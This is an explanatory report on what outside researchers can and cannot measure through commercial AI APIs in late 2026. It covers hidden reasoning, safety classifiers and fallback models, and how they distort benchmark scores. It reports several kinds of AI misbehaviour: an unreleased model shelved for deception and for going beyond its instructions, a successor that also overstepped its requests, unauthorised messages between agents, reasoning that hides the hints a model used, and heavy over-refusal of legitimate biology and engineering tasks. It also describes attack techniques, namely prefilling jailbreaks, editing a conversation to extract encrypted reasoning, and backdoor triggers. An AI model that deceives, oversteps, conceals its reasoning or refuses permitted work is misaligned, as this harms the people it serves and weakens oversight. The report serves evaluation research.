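Anyone with an API account could run that comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, because the judges would need only the finished answers. Researchers need more than the answers if they want to know how confident a model was or why it answered as it did. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer several of the features that would help, at least on their strongest models.

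The table shows what customers could get in late November 2026. It is based mainly on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and on OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and *Changelog*, a dated list of API changes.

| Feature | Research that needs it | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | How confident a model is, and what it has memorised | None on GPT-6 Astra, so probably none | None |
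| Reasoning text | Whether the stated reasons are the real ones | Optional summary | Optional summary |
| Control of the answer's first words | Whether refusals hold once an answer has begun | Earlier replies only | Rejected |
| Temperature (randomness) | Repeatable answers, or rare ones | Fixed on GPT-6 Astra, so probably fixed | Fixed |
| Switching reasoning off | What a model can do without reasoning | No | No |
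| Price per million tokens | Large samples | For the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol: $2 input, $10 output | $8 input, $40 output |

Google also hides its models' raw reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API returns only the final output by default, but customers can turn on summaries of the model's thoughts.

### Log-probabilities

Log-probabilities are the most direct way to measure calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 80% of the answers it assigns an 80% probability are correct. With log-probabilities, a researcher can ask a multiple-choice question once and read off the probability of each option, instead of asking many times and counting the answers. Asking the model how confident it is would also take fewer queries than repeated sampling, but its stated confidence may not match its probabilities. Losing log-probabilities hampers memorisation research more, because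 no one could sample enough answers to find a passage with a 10⁻²⁷ chance of appearing.

OpenAI allows log-probabilities on GPT-6 models only when reasoning is switched off. According to OpenAI, users can switch it off on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 Astra. One user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traced the restriction back to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

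OpenAI's GPT-6 guide gives no reason for the restriction. Security is a likely reason, since researchers have used log-probabilities to work out part of a model's design. But OpenAI could instead ban requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias, as Carlini and colleagues proposed.

A better argument for the restriction is that log-probabilities reveal less about a model that reasons first. The probability that such a model gives a particular answer is a sum over everything it might write beforehand:

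P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

Suppose the model's reasoning leads to B in seven runs out of ten and to C in the other three, and each time it gives its choice a 99% probability. A single request would usually show 99% for B, although the model chooses B only about 70% of the time. Researchers measuring calibration would therefore have to repeat the question anyway. This argument doesn't apply to memorisation tests, which work best without reasoning.

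### Hidden reasoning

Researchers use the reasoning text to check whether a model's stated reasons are the ones that affected its answer. They ask a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned only 25% of the hints it had used, and DeepSeek's R1 mentioned 39%. Outsiders could repeat the test because Anthropic showed customers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's full reasoning and DeepSeek had published R1's weights.

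On the newest closed models, outside researchers can't properly repeat the test of whether a model's reasoning mentions a hint it was given. According to Anthropic's migration guide for Fable 5, the API never returns the raw reasoning, only an optional summary. OpenAI also offers summaries, though customers may first have to verify their organisation. If a summary doesn't mention the hint, the raw reasoning may still have mentioned it, and only the developer can check. OpenAI does report how many reasoning tokens the model used, so outsiders can measure how much reasoning a question took.

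Both companies have tightened their rules to prevent distillation, or training one model on another's output. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API returns Claude's reasoning as an encrypted block, which the customer sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from it. A customer could edit the conversation before the block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. The API now returns an error when it detects such an edit, unless the customer agrees to drop the reasoning. This check applies to every account on Fable 5.2.

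The check also rules out a useful experiment, in which a researcher changes one earlier message, keeps the model's reasoning the same and sees whether its next answer changes. Results are also harder to replicate, because only the account that created a reasoning block, or one linked to it, can use it. A second team that continues a published Fable 5.2 transcript has to do so without the original reasoning. Anthropic set this rule partly to protect privacy, since the blocks can contain private information that people sharing a transcript can't see.

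The concern about distillation is credible, because reasoning is valuable training data and a copied model could gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But Anthropic describes campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, whereas a study of hints might need only a few thousand answers from one identifiable team. Anthropic and OpenAI could give approved researchers a small monthly allowance of raw reasoning. Some risk would remain, because even a small set of good examples can help train another model. The companies accepted a similar risk when they showed METR raw reasoning from their most capable internal models.

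### The first words, temperature and effort

Prefilling means writing the first words of a model's reply and letting the model continue. A researcher might start the reply to a harmful request with "Sure, here are the steps" to see whether the model still stops. If it doesn't, its safety training may affect little more than the opening words. Fable 5.2 rejects prefilled replies, and Anthropic recommends using the system prompt instead. The migration guide doesn't give a reason, but safety is a plausible one because prefilling is a well-known jailbreak. This is one of the easier restrictions to defend, since allowing prefilling would give attackers a simple tool, and researchers can still study its general effect on open models, though not how Fable 5.2 itself would respond.

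Temperature controls how random the answers are. The model divides its score for each possible next token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher, the model picks it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. At 0, it always picks the higher one. A low temperature makes answers easier to repeat, and a high one makes rare answers more common, as in the Llama 2 experiment with 50 tries per request. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature customers may set for that model.

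The main setting researchers can still control is effort, which affects how much a model reasons. The default is high for Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5, so a tester who leaves both at their defaults is partly comparing effort settings. Limits on output length can also distort results, because hidden reasoning counts towards them and may use up the whole allowance before the model writes an answer. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens at first.

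### Why identical requests get different answers

Most of the variation comes from random sampling, but some remains even when the temperature is set to zero. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the last digits of a sum. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A company's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the calculations. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may change too.

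Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab showed in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) that a model's answers can vary with batch size, the number of requests processed together. They sent an open Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the model's calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical. Outsiders can't make that change to a closed model. Some APIs have accepted a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, but a seed doesn't control rounding in those calculations. When OpenAI introduced one in 2023, it promised only that answers would be mostly consistent.

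The developer may also change the system between two requests. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made them worse at understanding images. The models kept the same names, and OpenAI advised customers to rerun any tests that involved images. A snapshot fixes the weights, but the software around them can still change. OpenAI also sells access to chat-latest, a name that always points to the newest ChatGPT model, so it is a poor choice for research that others might want to repeat.

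### What twenty answers can show

Suppose a tester gives GPT-6 Astra the same task 20 times, and in 3 of its reports (15%) it leaves out a problem that it knew about. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, uses this formula:

interval = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is 0.206 ± 0.154, so the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 36%.

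If GPT-6.2 Astra then leaves out the problem in 7 of 20 reports (35%), the tester can't conclude that the fault has become more common, even though the observed rate has more than doubled. The new interval, 18% to 57%, overlaps with the old one, and by Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time even if the two versions behaved identically. With 400 runs of each version and the same shares, the intervals would shrink to 12–19% and 30–40%, and the difference would be clear.

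Even 400 runs of one task measure only how the model behaves on that task, so a tester who wants a general result should use many different tasks. When comparing two models, it also helps to alternate between them. If the tester finishes one before starting the other, a software change in between could look like a difference between the models.

Running a larger sample of short tasks is fairly cheap. If each run uses 1,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, including hidden reasoning, 400 runs cost about $83 on Fable 5.2 and $21 on GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI cuts its GPT-6.2 Astra token prices by 40% for customers who can wait up to eight hours. Since late October, it has also offered eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business subscribers up to $500 a month in free API credits.

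Rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time, can be a bigger obstacle. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may stop outsiders from collecting enough answers for statistically significant results. Companies need some limits because their computing power is finite. But OpenAI moves customers to a higher usage tier as their total spending grows, which favours established businesses over a university group running its first study.

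### The end of fine-tuning at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, which already prevents newcomers from repeating the original emergent misalignment experiment. Other researchers with ordinary access will also lose the ability to repeat it, because OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from them on 6 January 2027 and plans to retire the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots eight days later.

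OpenAI gave no reason in its notice. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI-written code, reported that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud service and Claude through Amazon's. Open models can also still be fine-tuned. The change also ends the risk that a customer will weaken an OpenAI model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, so outsiders have less need to test for that. But OpenAI still trains its own models, and outsiders lose a way to study how narrow training on bad examples might affect them.

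### Is customer access enough?

Casper and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, repeat several of that paper's reasons. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so their results depend heavily on which ones they think of. Sending prompts has also proved an unreliable way to detect jailbreaks and backdoors.

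A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²³ sequences, far too many to test. An auditor with white-box access can search more efficiently by calculating how small changes to the input affect the model's internal signals. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

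Without needing access to model weights, ordinary customers have already found important problems, including GPT-4o's sycophancy, ChatGPT's memorised training data and dozens of universal jailbreaks.

A list of problems that customers found can't include problems that only deeper access would reveal. Some of the best-known outside work also relied on model internals that happened to be available elsewhere, such as the open weights that Zou and colleagues used to compute their jailbreaks.

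The two positions conflict less than they seem to because they concern different claims. A single reproducible answer can show that a model has a fault. An audit usually has to support the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability or hidden behaviour, and finding nothing is good evidence for that only if the search was thorough. White-box access can't prove the absence of a fault either, but it rules out more possibilities for the same effort. Casper and colleagues are therefore right about audits, but their argument doesn't justify dismissing what customers find.

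### Intermediate arrangements

Developers can give evaluators much more access than customers get without handing over the weights. Charnock and colleagues pair their black-box, grey-box and white-box levels of access with increasing amounts of information about the model. Each level adds to the one before, and they match each to a standard for "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level and EU standard | Access to the model | Examples of information | When it might be suitable |
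|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "best practice" | Answers and raw reasoning, with classifiers switched off if necessary | System prompt, list of safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| 2, "state of the art" | Log-probabilities, some internal signals, unfiltered fine-tuning | Methods and sample sizes of internal tests, classifier thresholds | Significant jumps in capability |
| 3, "more innovative" | All internal signals, and direct tests of the classifiers | Full internal test reports, red-teaming transcripts | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

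The deeper levels of access rely on structured access, in which a researcher sends a request through a special API and the company's servers run the analysis and return the results without releasing the weights. Companies can also set accounts to expire automatically, log every action, or require evaluators to work on site. Secure enclaves, which protect data while a computer processes it, could allow more sensitive work, but for now they require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

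Different kinds of access can partly make up for one another. For example, log-probabilities reduce the number of answers an evaluator needs, which helps when time is short. But a backdoor would still be hard to find from answers alone, however much documentation or time the evaluator had. Deeper access also takes company staff time and creates a risk of leaks. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage both with methods that other industries already use. That seems reasonable for a few vetted groups but much harder for thousands of hobbyists.

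The access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for specialists don't fill this gap. OpenAI's Daybreak gives approved security teams models for defensive work, including some trained specifically for cybersecurity, and a separate programme offers a biology model to approved life scientists. Organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can use Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same technical restrictions as Fable 5.2. These programmes help people use the models in their own work. Both companies have also given academic researchers free credits, which make studies cheaper but don't give access to anything hidden. Anyone who wants the raw reasoning of either company's newest model has to negotiate for it, and after getting it would no longer count as an unaffiliated tester.

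## Capabilities hidden by safeguards

When an API withholds log-probabilities or raw reasoning, a tester still knows which model wrote the answer. Testers of Claude Fable 5 couldn't take even that for granted. Its classifiers passed some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so a published "Fable 5" score may describe:

- the underlying model, with no classifiers in the way;
- the safeguarded model, if blocked requests count as failures; or
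- a blend, if Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests and its answers count.

Customers can measure the safeguarded model and the blend, but not the underlying model. Fable 5 is a good test of how much this matters because Anthropic published some scores for Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks Fable 5's blocks on cybersecurity and biology.

### What happens to a blocked request

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5's new classifiers look for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes automatically to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The API returns a refusal with a reason, unless the customer has turned on fallback. Some other Claude interfaces always fall back. One of these was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which recorded the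 switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that evaluators had to search those logs to learn which model had done the work.

*Fallbacks*, a guide to testing software that UK AISI publishes and many evaluators use, warns that a refused task typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a genuine failure. If the evaluator turns on fallback, which passes refused requests to another model, the software records which model answered, but Anthropic's API no longer reports which kind of concern caused the refusal.

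Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* cites early data from Anthropic in which fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a fallback. Evaluators encountered fallbacks much more often, presumably because benchmarks contain more science and security questions than ordinary work does.

### How four evaluators handled it

| Evaluator | Approach | Result for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Counted Opus 4.8's answers on the roughly 8% of tasks that fell back | 64.9 on its Intelligence Index, in first place |
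| Vals AI | Published one score with fallback and another counting refusals as failures | 75.14% and 74.92% on its overall index |
| Agents' Last Exam | Separated the tasks Fable 5 did alone from those Opus 4.8 took over | 22.8% alone, 17.6% with Opus 4.8, 22.0% combined |
| ARC Prize Foundation | Declined to run its private test at launch | None at first |

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, objected to Anthropic's requirement that every Fable 5 user let the company keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize requires companies whose models it tests to keep nothing, because its private questions are useful only while they stay private. It must have found a way to test the model later, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2.

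Vals AI, which tests models on professional and academic tasks, explained in *Claude Fable 5* (2026) that it turned on fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. It published scores with and without fallback, which showed that the refusals hardly affected the overall index.

Artificial Analysis, which had access before launch, measured what a customer with fallback turned on would get. This helps buyers but makes small differences between models hard to interpret. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 61 points and Fable 5 "with fallback" 60. Some of Fable 5's points came from its fallback, Opus 4.8, so a one-point gap can't show which of the two newer models was more capable.

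The most informative comparison comes from Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional tasks whose leaders include UC Berkeley's RDI centre, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam*. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone. On the same tasks, Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% and GPT-5.5 passed 23.8%. GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of the full set, so the tasks Fable 5 did alone weren't noticeably easier for GPT-5.5 than the rest.

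The combined score of 22.0% is hard to reconcile with the evaluators' report that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks. Combining 22.8% and 17.6% gives 22.0% only if Opus 4.8 took over about 15% of the work. Perhaps the evaluators ran each task several times and counted it as refused if Fable 5 refused in at least one run.

### What the GPQA Diamond scores show

Fable 5's result on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, depended heavily on the scoring rule. Vals AI scored it at 93.18% with fallback to Opus 4.8, which put it in second place. With refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and placed 94th. Opus 4.8 therefore contributed 37.6 percentage points, or about 75 correct answers, and Fable 5 contributed 110.

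Neither figure is the underlying model's score. The three are related as follows:

safeguarded score = share answered correctly by Fable

blended score = safeguarded score + (share refused × Opus 4.8's accuracy on refused questions)

underlying score = safeguarded score + (share refused × Fable's accuracy on refused questions, had it answered)

Outsiders can't observe Fable's accuracy in the last line, and it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The safeguarded score is therefore a lower limit on what the underlying model can do, apart from chance variation between runs. The blended score is neither a lower nor an upper limit, because Opus 4.8 might correctly answer questions that Fable would have got wrong.

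The two published scores give a range for Fable's refusal rate. Opus 4.8 correctly answered 37.6% of the questions, so Fable must have refused at least that many. Fable correctly answered 55.6%, so it can't have refused more than 44.4%. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer was therefore between 89% and 100%.

The underlying model's accuracy on the refused questions may differ from its accuracy on the ones Fable answered, because the classifiers select questions by subject. Most of the answered questions were probably about physics and most of the refused ones about biology or chemistry, and a model can be better at one subject than another. On the public evidence alone, the underlying model's accuracy on the full test could have been anywhere from 55.6% to 100%.

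Anthropic reported a GPQA Diamond score of 94.1% for Mythos 5, so the lower limit was about 38.5 points too low. The blend came within a point of Anthropic's figure, but only because Opus 4.8 also scores very high on this test. Anthropic considers the test too easy to be worth reporting for future models.

A blend can also contain nothing from the model it is named after. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled version, a task that Fable 5's cyber classifiers block. DeepLearning.AI's chart shows Fable 5 falling back to Opus 4.8 on 100% of the benchmark, so a customer testing Fable 5 would have gotten Opus 4.8's score. Anthropic reported 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8, depending on how many sessions each model had to work on a program.

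Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding through typed commands, falls between these extremes. Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back in 20.9% of runs. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in the other runs, fallback lowered its score by about 18 points in the affected runs.

Anthropic measured these Mythos 5 scores itself, but outsiders can partly check its results where the classifiers rarely interfere. Anthropic reported 95% for Fable 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and Vals AI got 95.00%. This match makes Anthropic's other scores more credible, though it is weak evidence about scores on the blocked subjects.

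### Limits that users couldn't see

According to the system card that Anthropic published on 9 June, Fable 5's original limits on AI development made the model less effective at tasks such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. The card said these interventions would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic has since removed this passage, but a comment on Hacker News' *System Card* thread preserves it.

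Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers whose models might be just as dangerous but less well protected. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Goldman (2026), *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

Sayash Kapoor, who researches how to evaluate AI, argued that evaluators could no longer distinguish a model's failures from the developer's interference. This is a strong argument. Testers can count visible refusals and calculate how far the true score might be above the measured one. When interference is hidden, the measured score is still a lower limit, but outsiders can't calculate the gap because they don't know what share of responses was affected.

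Anthropic later described the original mechanism as modifying the model's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures. The launched version may not have caused them, but an evaluator who saw such failures would naturally have attributed them to the model.

The 0.03% figure should reassure most customers, but not someone testing whether Fable 5 can do AI research, since nearly all of their requests could fall within that 0.03%. Outsiders also have good reason to track this ability, since OpenAI and Anthropic both treat it as a possible severe risk.

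Safeguarded scores are worth publishing for buyers, because customers only ever get the safeguarded product. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* similarly argues that a score without the visible classifiers would describe a version the public can't use. But safeguarded scores aren't the only ones that matter, because they don't help a customer who relies on a deliberately weakened answer, or a researcher who wants to know how dangerous the weights would be if someone stole them.

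Many of the critics did not object to visible refusals. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models and writes Interconnects, found the cyber and biology filters frustrating but consistent with Anthropic's stated views. He called the hidden limits "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who had documented Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

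Within about a day, Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff". By 11 June it had revised the system card to say that requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to an Opus model, like other restricted requests. Anthropic kept the restriction but warned that the visible version might block more harmless requests.

The hidden limits belong under "disclosed" in the five classes used earlier, although Anthropic described them in just one paragraph of a 319-page document. Critics learned of them by reading that paragraph, not by testing the model. Testing might never have revealed them, because a model that is good at most programming but poor at building training pipelines could just have uneven abilities.

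### Fable's safeguards since June

The visible safeguards have changed several times, and the scores have changed with them. After the withdrawal on 12 June, Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new cyber classifier, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, an outside test, gives some idea of the classifier's effect on ordinary coding. The new release scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than the earlier release.

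Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the kind of data live software produces, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score fell by only two points on tasks that involved connecting systems, and it hardly changed on Mercor's tests of professional office work. Mercor attributes the loss to the classifier. Someone who compared only the headline scores might have concluded that the underlying model had got worse.

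For biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the safeguards. It had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. In August it retrained the classifier, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in Anthropic's own tests. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research.

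Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, kept the same biology safeguards. Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its cyber safeguards would mistakenly block fewer requests than Fable 5's had at launch, and would let everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code. Vals AI found that 8.6% of Fable 5.1's Terminal-Bench 2.1 runs needed a fallback model, compared with the 20.9% Anthropic had reported for Fable 5. The set-ups differed, but the change is in the direction Anthropic described.

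Safeguards still heavily blocked other subjects. On Vals AI's SRE Bench (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks (74%). Counting those tasks as failures lowered the score from 22.90% to 10.69%.

Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it did alone (42%) and 32 of the 195 it did with help from its substitutes, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 (16%). The 67 tasks may have been easier, so this gap does not show that Fable 5.1 is far better than the substitutes. To find out, Vals AI would need to compare the models on those 67 tasks.

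The biology company LatchBio ran Fable 5.1 more than 10,000 times across its own benchmarks. The model refused every long task and nearly every task on drug development and biosecurity. On one drug-development benchmark, it answered only 7 of 100 tasks. Even if all seven answers were right, its score without refusals could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. LatchBio could still give examples of Fable 5.1 reasoning better about statistics than Opus 5, but it found the overall difference in ability very hard to measure.

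Some of the refusals are hard to defend on safety grounds. Fable 5.1 almost always refused work on how viruses escape immunity, which is understandable, but it also refused to interpret how human genetic variants affect drug response. It never refused tasks about zebrafish or mice.

The refusal rate also depended on the harness, the software that lets a model work as an agent. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 16.8% of the time in Claude Code and 49.3% in a harness called Pi. Opus 5, however, usually refused more often in Claude Code than in Pi. A refusal rate measured in one harness may therefore not hold in another.

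Outsiders can at least once again test models' ability to do AI research. The RSI Index from Vals AI consists of five tasks in which a model does language-model research by itself. Three days after Fable 5.1's release, Vals AI ranked the model first on the index, with 35.03% against 32.10% for Opus 5. A similar test of Fable 5 on its launch day could have been distorted without the testers knowing.

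Anthropic kept the same division between Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company had recently expanded its Life Sciences and Cyber Verification Programs, through which organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for access to Mythos.

### Safety against early warning

Anthropic has a strong case for blocking biology requests. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could find nowhere else. Harmful requests can also be hard to tell apart from medical research. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from studying the toxic parts of snake venom. Using a crude classifier that blocked nearly all biology requests let Anthropic release the model to other users weeks or months earlier than if it had waited for a precise one.

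These safeguards prevent ordinary customers from giving early warning about the abilities that matter most. In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but it found this much less clear than for earlier models. In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three pairs with one. Six pairs are too few to settle much, so an independent repeat would have been valuable. No Fable 5 customer could have done it, though some invited bodies tested the model without these safeguards.

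For biological weapons, the loss may be smaller than it seems, because few outsiders can recruit panels of biologists and publishing detailed results could help an attacker. The loss is probably greater for cybersecurity, where outsiders have plenty of expertise and can run many tests automatically.

The verification programmes, which are meant for people who use the models in their work, only partly make up for this. Even admitted users may face some restrictions, since the Life Sciences programme loosens the biology safeguards but does not remove them all.

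Anthropic could reduce the loss without giving anyone dangerous answers by running outsiders' benchmarks on Mythos and publishing the scores beside Fable's. It has already done something similar with CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, for which it used Artificial Analysis' grading of Mythos 5. Outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic to run the tests properly, and those with private questions would have to give them to Anthropic, which the ARC Prize Foundation had refused to do.

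## Model versions and internal deployments that the public never sees

Claude Mythos 5 is one of many versions that developers keep from ordinary customers. A developer saves copies of a frontier model during the months of training, and may then make several variants of the finished model for different purposes. Outside testers usually get one of these variants.

| Version | What it is | What it could reveal | Example |
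|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | A copy saved during training | When a fault appeared, and which abilities later training hid | ChatGPT's model before chat training |
| Helpful-only model | A version that never learned to refuse | What an attacker could do if every refusal failed | Versions that developers use in tests of dangerous abilities |
| Restricted release | A version with fewer safeguards, for approved customers | Abilities that the public safeguards block | Claude Mythos 5 |
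| Internal-only model | A model for the company's own research or other work | How far the company has got, and how the model behaves inside its systems | The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach |
| Abandoned release | A model the company planned to sell and then withheld | Which faults testing caught, and how strict the company's standard was | GPT-6.1 Astra |

Checkpoints are useful because different stages of training do different things. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that a model gets its abilities mainly from pretraining, the long first stage, while later fine-tuning shapes its behaviour and can bring out or suppress abilities. A series of checkpoints can also show when a fault emerged. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that unauthorised messages between AI agents became more common during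 one training run, a trend that a customer who tests only the finished model can't see.

OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch in October 2026, although it sold a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September and OpenAI confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back.

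Pre-release testing had therefore caught a serious problem, and the public seldom hears about such successes. But OpenAI's explanation gave no rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the unreleased model fell short. Seven weeks later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, and users soon complained that it, too, did more than they had asked. Someone with access to both models could check whether OpenAI had largely fixed the fault or whether the new model had barely passed testing, but customers can compare GPT-6.2 Astra only with the older GPT-6 Astra.

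### Public names whose contents change

A model's public name can refer to more than one version. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and entered a different version of it on LMArena, a site where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that this version ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it "experimental", but many users assumed it was the model they could download. They noticed the difference when the public version gave plainer answers with fewer emojis.

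LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reprinted, that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised to suit human preferences. The site changed its rules and added the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o.

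The votes were evidence that people liked the experimental version's answers, but they revealed little about the product because customers couldn't get that version. Outsiders discovered the mismatch quickly only because the difference in style was obvious. They might not have noticed if Meta had entered a version that differed only in, for example, its accuracy on medical questions.

More often, the version behind a name changes over time. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 by asking each whether 1,000 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but the June version wrote only about four characters on average, the length of "[No]", compared with 638 for the March version. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

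Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the study had measured behaviour, not ability. Its first version asked whether numbers were prime but used only primes, so a model that always answered "yes" would have got a perfect score. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In their view, neither version could really tell the two apart.

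The revised study, with 500 primes and 500 composites, makes it possible to check this objection.

| GPT-4 version | Primes it got right | Composites it got right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The objection fits the June version well, since answering "composite" every time would score 50%, but it fits the March version less well, because that version recognised 70% of the composites. The two tests probably disagree because Chen and colleagues chose their composites at random, so more than half were probably even, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any with a factor below 30. The March version could apparently spot easy composites but guessed on hard ones. With this prompt, the June version no longer distinguished even the easy composites from primes. It might have done so with a different prompt, so the result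 doesn't show that it had lost the ability.

The study's coding test had a similar weakness. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, but the June version added text around the code, and the researchers didn't check whether the code itself was correct. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to tell whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

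For research on safeguards, though, behaviour matters more than ability. The study's sensitive questions included how to make money while breaking the law. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June. A refusal rate measured in March would have been badly out of date by June, whether or not the model's underlying abilities had changed.

### When a snapshot disappears

Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions because OpenAI still offered both as dated snapshots. Narayanan and Kapoor needed the same snapshots to test the models on 500 composite numbers. If OpenAI had retired the March version by then, they could have pointed out that the original test contained only primes, but they couldn't have shown how much this affected the result.

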